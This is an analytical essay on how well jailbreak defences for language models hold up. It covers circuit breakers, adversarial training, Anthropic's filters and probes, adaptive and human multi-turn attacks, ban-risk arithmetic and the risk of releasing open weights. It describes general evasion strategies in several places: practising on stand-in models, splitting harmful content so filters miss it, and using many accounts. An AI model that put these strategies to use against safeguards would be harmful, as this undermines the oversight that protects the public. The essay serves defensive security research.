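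*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of why training against altered embeddings can protect a model from attacks on its input. Fu and Wang study a much simpler network, which reads a list of worked numerical examples and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker alters the embeddings of the examples during training, and the last few examples themselves during testing. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the network's error in the test, and this limit falls as the training radius ε, the maximum size of the changes to the embeddings, grows. This supports the idea that the protection carries over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't show how much protection a chatbot gets.

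In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, a larger radius ε made the model harder to attack but less useful, so a developer can't simply choose a very large one.

### Three tests of a defence

A defence can face attacks prepared in three ways:

1. on an undefended model
2. on another model with a similar defence
3. on the defended model itself, by an attacker who adapts to it

If a defended model resists prompts developed on an undefended one, that is weak evidence that the defence works. A program searching for prompts on an ordinary Llama model stops once that model complies, so it never adjusts them to get past the defence. If the prompts then fail on a version with circuit breakers, this shows only that those particular prompts don't work on it. They may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, since prompts found this way often fail on other undefended models too. The test is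 still relevant to everyday misuse, because many people will copy a prompt and give up when it fails.

Attackers get much better practice on a stand-in model with a defence similar to the target's. Some evidence for this comes from image classifiers. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) describes an experiment in which attacks built up over several steps transferred more easily between networks given the same kind of training. This matters for closed models because the defence methods are public. Zou and colleagues published their code, so anyone with a suitable open-weight model could add circuit breakers to it in well under an hour and practise attacks on the result.

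The language-model studies described here do not report preparing attacks on one defended model and trying them on another. That test would most closely match the situation of a company that applies a published defence to a private model.

Adaptive attacks are the hardest test. An attacker without the weights can still adapt by reading the model's replies. A defence that survives an adaptive attack will probably survive transferred ones too, but only if the adaptive attack was strong.

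### When a defence only hides the gradients

Researchers working on image classifiers learned to distrust white-box tests that a defence passes too easily. Some defences make a model's gradients flat, random or otherwise misleading, so attacks that rely on those gradients fail. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them using a different classifier, whose gradients work, and then try them on the defended one.

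Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box ones fail, the defence is probably just hiding its gradients (*Defense Through Diverse Directions*, 2020).

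In adversarial training, a network trained against quick attacks made from its own gradients can learn to weaken those attacks instead of learning to resist strong ones. Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, therefore also trained the network on attacks made with other, fixed networks, whose gradients it could not affect. This made it considerably better at resisting attacks transferred from networks not used in training, but more vulnerable to white-box attacks, which require access to its weights. That tradeoff is bad for an open-weight model but may be worthwhile for a closed one.

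A defence that only hides gradients adds almost no protection to a closed model. Outsiders already can't see the model's gradients, and they get around this by preparing the attack on another model.

Some results for language models look like the warning sign. R2D2 resisted a white-box search for adversarial strings but failed against ordinary-language prompts from elsewhere. The comparison is unfair, though, because the two attacks differ in more than their access to the model. The white-box search only adds a string to the request, while the other attack can rewrite all of it. R2D2 may have learned to resist only added strings. To test that explanation, researchers would have to give both attackers the same freedom to change the prompt.

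### What happened when outsiders attacked the defences

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated one of the original tests of circuit breakers, an attack on embeddings, with three simple changes. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 8B and 15.7% on Mistral 7B. Two of the changes raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. The third change was to draw 20 answers to each request during the attack and count the attack as successful if any was harmful, which brought both rates to 100%.

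The original test was therefore too weak, but the new result doesn't mean much for closed models, because their users can't edit embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call the attack unrealistically strong for judging such models, and Zou and colleagues had also called it unrealistically strong. The attack also had a 100% success rate on three ordinary models, so it doesn't reveal a weakness specific to circuit breakers.

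Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, ran a test much closer to real use. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 harmful requests. The testers couldn't see the models' weights or internal values. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. Human reviewers and a judge model had to agree that an answer was harmful. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, two of which used the weights, and counted a success whenever any of the six worked on a request.

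| Defence, all on Llama 3 8B | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Training to refuse at any point in an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, a closed model with circuit breakers | 0% (its makers' own tests) | 70.4% |

Human testers without access to the weights did several times better than automated attacks with access. Cygnet's private weights gave it no visible protection from the human testers, who broke it more often than the open-weight model with circuit breakers, even though Cygnet had looked safer in automated tests.

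Li and colleagues warn that the two columns are not a fair comparison. The automated attacks used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Human attackers also cost far more than automated attacks. Zou and colleagues had claimed protection only for single-turn conversations, so the human results don't contradict their claim. But a closed service still has to withstand attacks in long conversations.

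Several of the testers' broad approaches worked on all four defences, which the researchers take as a sign of shared weaknesses. But one tester, who had relied on a particular approach to break Cygnet, found it almost useless against latent adversarial training and had to find another. The testers' skill at finding new approaches apparently carried over best from one defence to another.

The most severe results come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. An attacking model that improved its prompts by reinforcement learning succeeded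 100% of the time against circuit breakers. Against MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains models to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the defenses' failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. Citing evidence from image classifiers, they say adversarial training gives meaningful protection only when the attacker keeps adapting to the model throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack that attacker uses. This explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because their training set contains harmful answers and no attacks. It fits R2D2's results better, since R2D2 was trained against an adapting attacker and gained little protection beyond that attacker's methods.

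The 12 defences did not include latent or continuous adversarial training, so the strongest evidence against those is still the 75.4% from Scale AI's testers. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard it was to break. A success rate of 100% means that circuit breakers cannot be a model's only protection, but a company can't infer from it how much circuit breakers would slow down an attacker who has to pay for each query and might lose the account.

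Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. This fits the earlier evidence that the jailbreaks that transfer best are those for which attackers least need a stand-in model's weights. In a subset of their tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

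### The cost in wrongful refusals

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so the results above need to be read alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests. Zou and colleagues counted refusals on 500 such requests that real people had sent to a chatbot.

| Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B with adversarial training (R2D2) | 10.6% |
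| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, a closed model of the time | 20.6% |

The extra 4 percentage points on Llama 3 would mean 40,000 more refusals per million harmless requests, though the rate for Claude 3 Opus was much higher still. The increase may be acceptable for a system handling sensitive subjects, but it would be a noticeable loss for a general assistant.

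R2D2's problem was worse than one would infer from its 10.6%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it would refuse even to tell a story if the request was a blunt command. Its harmful training examples had mostly been blunt commands, so it had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. They also explain why earlier tests missed this. Many tests of general ability leave out chat formatting, and R2D2 refused mainly when that formatting was present, so it could look capable in those tests and safe in others without being both under the same conditions.

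Latent adversarial training seems to do less damage. On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues report that compliance with harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones fell from 97.6% to 96.2% with this method and to 93.8% with R2D2. However, one of Scale AI's testers wrote that all the defended models were too safe and that, as a user, they would look for something else. Others complained that a model with circuit breakers could start producing gibberish and continue for the rest of the conversation. These comments were voluntary and came from people whose job was to provoke the models, so ordinary users would probably have such problems less often.

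### Newer versions

Work since 2024 has concentrated on adversarial training that needs less computation and covers more kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some text attacks to the internal ones and takes about as long to run as continuous adversarial training. Combining them addresses a weakness of each, since text attacks are realistic but slow to find and internal attacks are quick to find but artificial. The same paper describes a 2025 result that the length of added prompt strings a model can resist grows with the square of the length it trained on. By that rule, doubling the length in training would protect against strings four times as long, though the rule does not apply to persuasive conversations.

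Fu and Wang used their theory to design another version of continuous adversarial training, called ER-CAT. Their proof suggests that a model resists attacks better if its embedding step neither stretches nor shrinks its inputs too much in any direction, so they add a penalty for uneven stretching. They report that ER-CAT balances resistance and usefulness better than continuous adversarial training alone, based on tests with six language models and six common attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026) also aims to make adversarial training more efficient, and identifies the computation needed to generate text attacks as a main obstacle.

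Tests against common attacks are a sensible start, but circuit breakers also did well in such tests before people and adaptive programs broke them. The newer methods need to face the same kinds of attackers before a developer can rely on them. It is also uncertain whether continuous adversarial training works as well on larger models. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and lacked the resources to try models with 70 billion or more.

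### What a closed developer gains by hiding a defended model

Cygnet is the clearest public example of a closed model with circuit breakers. Gray Swan offered it through its own service in 2024, and Scale AI's testers accessed it there. Kolter has said that developers now train models explicitly to resist jailbreaks, which suggests that some form of this training is common, but he doesn't specify the method. A developer could use circuit breakers or latent adversarial training in a larger system without announcing it.

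Keeping the weights private restores part of the value of these defences. It rules out the embedding attack that reached a 100% success rate and prevents anyone from fine-tuning the defence away. This helps circuit breakers substantially, since they looked weakest when attackers could edit embeddings. Attackers can't get around the lack of access by changing the internals of a stand-in model, because such changes rarely carry over between separately trained models.

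It does not restore protection against someone who simply talks to the model, as the 70.4% attack success rate on Cygnet shows. Keeping a defence's workings secret may not add much protection either. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, depends on a hidden test prompt. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time with an attack that used no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

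The benefit also depends on how unusual the private model is. Cygnet's makers built it on Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public, and they also published a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. An attacker could therefore have practised on a model closely related to Cygnet, with much the same defence. A model would be harder to imitate if the company trained it from scratch and chose its own examples of harm, even if it used the same published method.

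An attacker without a good substitute model has to practise on the live service, which helps the developer only if the service limits the attempts or reacts to them. Scale AI's testers faced no limit on how many messages they could send within their half hour. Cygnet ended the conversation in the public chat window when a circuit breaker tripped, but the testers could continue through Gray Swan's API. Li and colleagues excluded jailbreaks that worked only after a trip. Including them would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

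## What filters, monitoring and patching add

Circuit breakers and adversarial training change the model itself. Because the methods are published, an attacker can apply them to an open-weight model and practise attacking the result. The rest of a closed service is harder to copy. A prompt developed on an open-weight model alone must also get past the service's filters and monitors, and the attacker must avoid being banned.

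How much protection filters add depends on whether they miss the same prompts that get past the target model's safety training. Suppose 30% of transferred prompts get past the training and the filters miss 5% of all transferred prompts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% of transferred prompts succeed. If every prompt the filters miss also gets past the training, 5% succeed.

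| Layer | What it examines | What an attacker can practise on at home |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt | Published filters, which may or may not resemble the private one |
| Output filter | The answer, as the model writes it | Published filters again |
| Reasoning monitor | The steps that some models write out before answering | A home-made monitor on an open model's reasoning |
| Internal monitor | The model's representations | A home-made monitor on an open model's representations |
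| Account controls | A user's requests over time | Nothing |

Reasoning monitors have the least published evidence of the first four, and the tests below concern filters and internal monitors.

An attacker may be able to practise evading an internal monitor by training their own on the stand-in model. They couldn't copy a monitor from one model to the other, because separately trained models have very different internal activations. But if the two models group the same prompts together, as Angell and colleagues found that similar models do, text that evades the attacker's monitor might also evade the real one. This is speculation, since the studies described here don't test it.

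### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic builds its filters from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. For example, the rules allow school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that fit each rule. Programs then translate and paraphrase this text or combine it with known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic trains the filters on the results. After each token, the output filter estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

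In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and they could learn which of their answers had passed and try again. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

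One report looked like a complete success at first because the service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Faults like this lie outside both the model and the filter, so an attacker practicing on an open model would not find them, and neither would a developer testing only the filter.

The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built cheaper, more lenient filters for chemical weapons only and tested them with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to under 5%. They also raised the refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. This test is closer to a transferred attack than the human test was, because nobody adjusted the prompts to the filters' responses.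 For the same reason, it doesn't show how the lenient filters would have performed against the people who attacked the prototype.

The researchers also took a sample of the participants' prompts and ran it with different layers switched on.

| What guarded the model | Prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input filter | 2% |
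| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Participants had often reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, which is probably why even the unguarded model gave so few harmful answers. They had also written these prompts to beat the filters, so the sample should, if anything, understate how well the filters work. Safety training, which an attacker can practise against beforehand, lowered the attackers' success rate by 2 percentage points, and the filters removed almost all the rest.

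### The 2026 design

Anthropic's further testing showed that attackers could evade the 2025 filters by splitting or disguising harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. This worked because each filter checked only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input filter with one that checks the prompt and the answer together, then looked for ways to reduce the computing power it needed. For each version, they paid outsiders to look for serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

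| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguards, relative to the older filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter first, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| An internal monitor first, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

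The reduction in compute is large and well established. Cunningham and colleagues also call the last system the most robust, but too few weaknesses were found to settle that. At the rate found for the system before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 weaknesses on average and, if discoveries are independent, one or none about half the time. The new design also accounts for little of the fall in refusals. They compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the older filters in 2025, but when they rebuilt those filters, the rate was only 0.073%.

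Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-filter version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins therefore doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists.

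The internal monitor is a linear probe, about the simplest kind of classifier there is. As the model processes token *t*, the probe takes the model's representations at every layer, joins them into one long list *r*, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = σ(w · r_t + b)

The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes these representations. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations.

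Training the probe is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful, and a probe that has to predict the final label from those sentences can do no better than 50%. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it, and count errors most heavily where the averaged score is highest. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score and still learn to react when the answer turns harmful.

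In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a filter model. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the filter at 0.45. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's and the filter's mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two filters of different sizes. That brings the system closer to the 1.5% in the earlier calculation than to the 5%, and suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of monitor than from adding another filter model.

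Methods that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two is a reason for caution, since an attacker might find a third that reduces accuracy less. Still, a study that counts every bypass as a success will overstate how much help the attacker got.

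### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

In a closed service, the model can refuse a request or a filter can stop the exchange. Practicing on an open-weight model prepares an attacker mainly for the model's refusals, but most published success rates don't separate refusals from filter blocks.

*Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduces a Safety Index made up of five tests. One checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A model scores well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with the refusals counting for more. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters, to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face.

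That is a sensible way to compare the obstacles an attacker faces, but a poor way to compare safety training, because a closed model's lead over an open one may come entirely from its filters. Artificial Analysis therefore also distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. If two closed models have the same score, but one relies on its filters and the other on its training, prompts developed on an open model should work better against the second.

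The same model can also have different safeguards depending on who sells it and to whom. An attacker whose prompt fails in the public chat window may succeed against the same model on another platform. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately.

### How long experts need

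The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks in leading models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, measures progress by how long the institute's team took to find one, which he calls a rough metric. The team took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. It has still jailbroken every model it has tried.

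For the first of these models, the team used an already public attack. Transfer makes this situation dangerous because someone with no particular skill could have done the same. Seven hours of work by specialists is a different kind of obstacle, though a small one for a well-funded group.

The team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow range of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes such gaps to companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers and extra training. More capable models are only slightly harder to break, according to data from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Jailbreaking the latest models took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, depending on the company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported large differences in cost as well.

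A company's strong result on biology is little evidence that its safeguards will hold against requests about fraud or hacking. A prompt prepared on an open model might fail completely for biology but work immediately for fraud or hacking.

### Practising offline and risking a ban

Offline practice helps an attacker most when attempts on the live service are risky. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that each attempt on the service succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the company bans the account with probability *q*; otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance *S* of succeeding before a ban is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing, keeping the account and succeeding later:

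S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

If *q* is 20% and each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p*), an attacker succeeds before being banned 21% of the time. If practice on an open-weight model raises *p* to 15%, the attacker succeeds 47% of the time. Both figures depend on *q*.

| Chance of a ban after a failed attempt | Success before a ban, without practice (p = 5%) | Success before a ban, with practice (p = 15%) |
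|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 90% |
| 20% | 21% | 47% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% |

A service that rarely bans anyone gives attackers nearly unlimited attempts, so practice on other models hardly matters. Strict monitoring lowers an attacker's chances with or without practice, but it makes practice relatively more valuable because the attacker gets fewer attempts. A company that improves its monitoring should expect serious attackers to do more of their work offline.

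The example assumes that *p* and *q* stay the same from one attempt to the next, that attempts are independent, and that one success is all the attacker needs. It also assumes that a ban ends the matter. Suppose instead that the attacker can open five accounts and that the company never connects them. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − S)⁵

or 69% without practice and 96% with it. Identity checks, or any other way of linking accounts, are therefore worth much more than the ban on a single account.

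Correlated failures, by contrast, make repeated attempts less useful. An average success rate of 15% might mean that every prepared prompt works 15% of the time, or that 15% of attackers have a prompt that always works on this service and the rest have one that never does. In the second case, the chance of success is 15%, not 47%, and sending the same prompt from more accounts adds nothing. The prompt injections that kept succeeding in the same few situations suggest that real attacks lie between these two cases.

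Public contests give some idea of a realistic *p*. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a contest in November 2026, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If *q* is 20%, an attacker's chance of success before a ban is about 1.5% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher. But only 1,179 participants broke a model, so an average *p* hides large differences in skill.

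There is much less evidence about *q*, so the 20% is only a placeholder. GovAI notes that evaluations mostly test the model's safeguards rather than the whole system, which includes access controls and monitoring after release. Outsiders could estimate *q* only by provoking bans, and a developer has good reason not to publish it.

### Attacking the service directly

An attacker can also work without a stand-in model, adapting attacks directly to the complete service, filters included, using only its replies. Experts broke Anthropic's two-filter system this way, and the UK institute's record also shows that the approach can work. Defenders reply that it takes substantial resources and is easy to notice.

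Anthropic's bounty supports the reply to some extent. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system to find one serious weakness, and they were allowed to keep trying after the filters blocked them. If every attempt had the same 1 in 198,000 chance of success, an ordinary attacker facing a 20% chance of a ban after each failure would need about 40,000 accounts on average. A skilled attacker would need far fewer, because people learn from their failures and their chance of success rises. It took 30 hours to find the one weakness. But on a live service, the failures an attacker learns from leave a record of blocked questions about weapons.

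This reply holds only if someone reviews that record and acts on it. It also assumes that attackers have to learn on the target. They can instead use a stand-in model to learn how to get past refusals before sending anything to the service, which leaves only the filters to work out there. By Anthropic's figures, though, the filters were harder to get past than the refusals.

### Patches

A patch can spoil an attack prepared in advance. To protect against a new threat, a developer using Anthropic's method can edit the rules, generate fresh examples and retrain the filter without changing the main model. Sharma and colleagues present this flexibility as a main advantage. Anthropic used the same kind of remedy, a new classifier, before it restored Claude Fable 5. An attacker who saved a working prompt in spring can't tell whether it still works in autumn without sending it, and the developer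 can see each attempt.

Developers have to know about a jailbreak before they can patch it. The UK institute reports the jailbreaks it finds to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and works with them on fixes, but a criminal who prepares a jailbreak offline and uses it sparingly leaves developers little to detect. Davies has found that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever there are determined adversaries.

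### Using transfer for defence

Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a small one, a developer can run the prompt through the small model first and check its answer. Cai and colleagues use several very small open-weight models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, to draft answers to each prompt. An existing filter then checks the prompt together with the drafts and either blocks the prompt or passes it to the large model. The drafts can be poor answers as long as they show what the prompt is designed to elicit.

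To test the idea, the researchers made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large open-weight models and collected more than 4 million answers from the small models. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts still differed between malicious and harmless prompts. On average, the system's rate of missed jailbreaks was 32.4% lower than that of a filter that read only the prompt and 17.38% lower than that of a filter that waited for the large model's answer. With Llama 3 70B, it also took 97% less time than the second filter. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

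The standard deviations around those averages were about 33% for the first comparison and 45% for the second, so the benefit over waiting for the real answer isn't reliable. The attacks were also static, whereas an attacker who knew about the drafts could look for a prompt that the large model understands and the small ones don't. Ciphers are an obvious worry because some models can't decode them, and the attacker can download the same small models to check.

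Defences can also transfer between models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested a lightweight defence that puts one example of an attack and a refusal before every prompt. They chose the best of 220 such examples for each of a few models, then tested those examples on other models in a collection of 79. They measured how similar two models were by comparing their answers to the same questions.

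A defence chosen for one model worked better on other models that behaved similarly. Defences from three well-chosen models gave the whole collection most of the benefit of tuning each model separately, which could save a lot of testing for a company that runs dozens of versions of a product. However, measuring similarity added little, since borrowing a defence from the most similar model beat borrowing one from the same provider by only 2%. In this part of the study, the researchers also used a crude test of harm, counting nearly every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

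Helm and colleagues' measure of similarity may turn out to be more important than the defence. It requires only the models' answers, whereas Angell and colleagues needed both models' internal values. Harmless questions worked about as well as harmful ones for predicting how easily a model could be jailbroken. Helm and colleagues didn't test whether attacks transfer better between models that their method rates as similar. If attacks do, an attacker could use a few dozen harmless questions to choose the best open stand-in for a closed model, and the developer would have no obvious reason to block those questions.

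## What transfer adds to the risk of releasing open weights

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually considers what people could do with that model. But jailbreaks can transfer between models, so the weights might also help attackers get past the safeguards of other companies, which had no say in the release. The marginal risk depends on what attackers could already do without the new model.

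### Six steps for assessing a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security, for assessing marginal risk. It mainly covers direct misuse of an open model, such as phishing or disinformation. The last column of the table applies the six steps to transfer.

| Step | Question to answer | Applied to transfer |
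|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Someone prepares jailbreaks on the new open model and uses them on a closed service |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without the release? | Attackers already have other open models and can also work directly on the service |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops it? | The closed model's safety training, filters, monitoring and account bans |
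| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What would the release add? | Extra successes with the new stand-in, compared with the best one already available |
| 5. Ease of defence | How easily could people counter the addition? | The closed model's developer can retrain its filters or limit attempts |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | How similar the two models are, and how much more the closed one can do |

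White-box leverage compares attackers who have an open stand-in with attackers who have none. The comparison in step 4 is stricter because many open models are already available, so it measures how much more the new model helps attackers than the best existing one does. If attackers would gain 11 percentage points from the new model and 10 from the best existing one, the release adds one point.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce. They also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. One of the six, a 2023 paper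 by Elizabeth Seger and others, in their view gave no evidence of how much open models would add to the risk of cyberattacks.

The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said it had ever seen. Anyone relying on the 2024 judgement today would need to repeat the analysis.

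The six steps are also not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps leave out the benefits of a release and cover only risks already identified.

### Two opposite conclusions from transfer

Because jailbreaks can transfer, releasing open weights can harm other developers. The company that publishes the weights gains users and goodwill, while another company has to deal with the resulting jailbreaks. The harm is large only if the new model is a better stand-in for the closed model than existing open models are, the closed model offers dangerous help that open models don't, and the extra jailbreaks get past the closed model's filters and monitoring.

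Few newly released open models are likely to be much better stand-ins for closed models than the ones attackers already have. Attackers can choose among many capable open models, and the jailbreaks that transfer best seem to be persuasive prompts, which people can write without access to any model's weights. The most likely exceptions are open siblings of closed models and close copies made by distillation. Whether the extra jailbreaks from a release would get past a closed model's safeguards depends on the company. None of FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks worked broadly on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

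The opposite argument is that transfer shows closed models are insecure too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how well the safeguards on closed services work. If a prompt prepared on a freely available model breaks a closed one, keeping the weights private was not protecting much, and publishing a similar model adds less risk than it seems to. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

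But a jailbroken closed model is less useful to an attacker than a downloaded open one. The company may notice the jailbreak, patch it and close the account, whereas someone running an open model can reuse a jailbreak indefinitely. An average of one half is also a poor estimate for any particular service, because services differ so much.

The argument can also become circular. Suppose that attackers could break closed models only because earlier open releases had given them somewhere to practise. Nobody can take those weights back, so it is fair to treat the resulting jailbreaks as given when judging one more release. But they would not be evidence that open release in general adds little risk, because open release would have caused them. The problem is probably less severe in practice, since the UK institute's testers and the experts who attacked Anthropic's filters have shown that people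 can break closed services by working on them directly.

### A worked example

Both arguments can be right about the same release. In an invented example where dangerous help can be measured in units, the best open model gives 60 units and a closed model gives 80. Attackers try the closed model first, break it 10% of the time, and otherwise use the open one.

Expected help = 60 + 0.10 × (80 − 60) = 62

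A company now releases a stronger open model that gives 70 units. It is also a slightly better stand-in for the closed model, so attackers break the closed model 14% of the time.

Expected help = 70 + 0.14 × (80 − 70) = 71.4

If the break rate had stayed at 10%, the result would have been 71, so transfer accounts for only 0.4 of the 9.4-unit rise.

Suppose instead that the company releases a weak model that is no more helpful than existing open models, but is so closely related to its closed model that the break rate rises to 40%.

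Expected help = 60 + 0.40 × (80 − 60) = 68

This time the rise is 6 units, all due to transfer. A test of the weak model's own abilities, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would show no added risk.

To see where the two arguments come in, let *o* be the help from the best open model, *c* the help from the closed one and *b* the break rate, with *o′* and *b′* for the values after the release. The rise in expected help is

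(1 − b)(o′ − o) + (b′ − b)(c − o′)

The first part is the help that the new open model gives directly. It is multiplied by 1 − b because attackers who could already break the closed model gain nothing from a weaker open one. This is the argument that insecure closed models make openness less risky. The stronger model's 10 extra units count as 9 at a break rate of 10%, and would count as only 5 at a break rate of 50%. The second part is the risk added through transfer, which falls to zero once open models are as helpful as the closed one.

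Transfer accounts for a small share of the rise, though the exact amount depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If we raise the break rate first, while the best open model still gives 60 units, the stronger model's transfer effect is 0.04 × 20, or 0.8 units instead of 0.4.

Averages are a poor guide if help is useless below some level. Suppose that an attack needs 75 units to work. Open models that give 60 or 70 units are then no use, so the chance of getting enough help equals the break rate. That chance is 10% at the start, 14% after the release of the stronger model, and 40% after the release of the weak but closely related one. The weak model is then much more dangerous to release, although it raised the average less. But if the attack needs only 65 units, the stronger model gives everyone enough help and nobody needs a jailbreak that transfers.

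### What defenders gain from open weights

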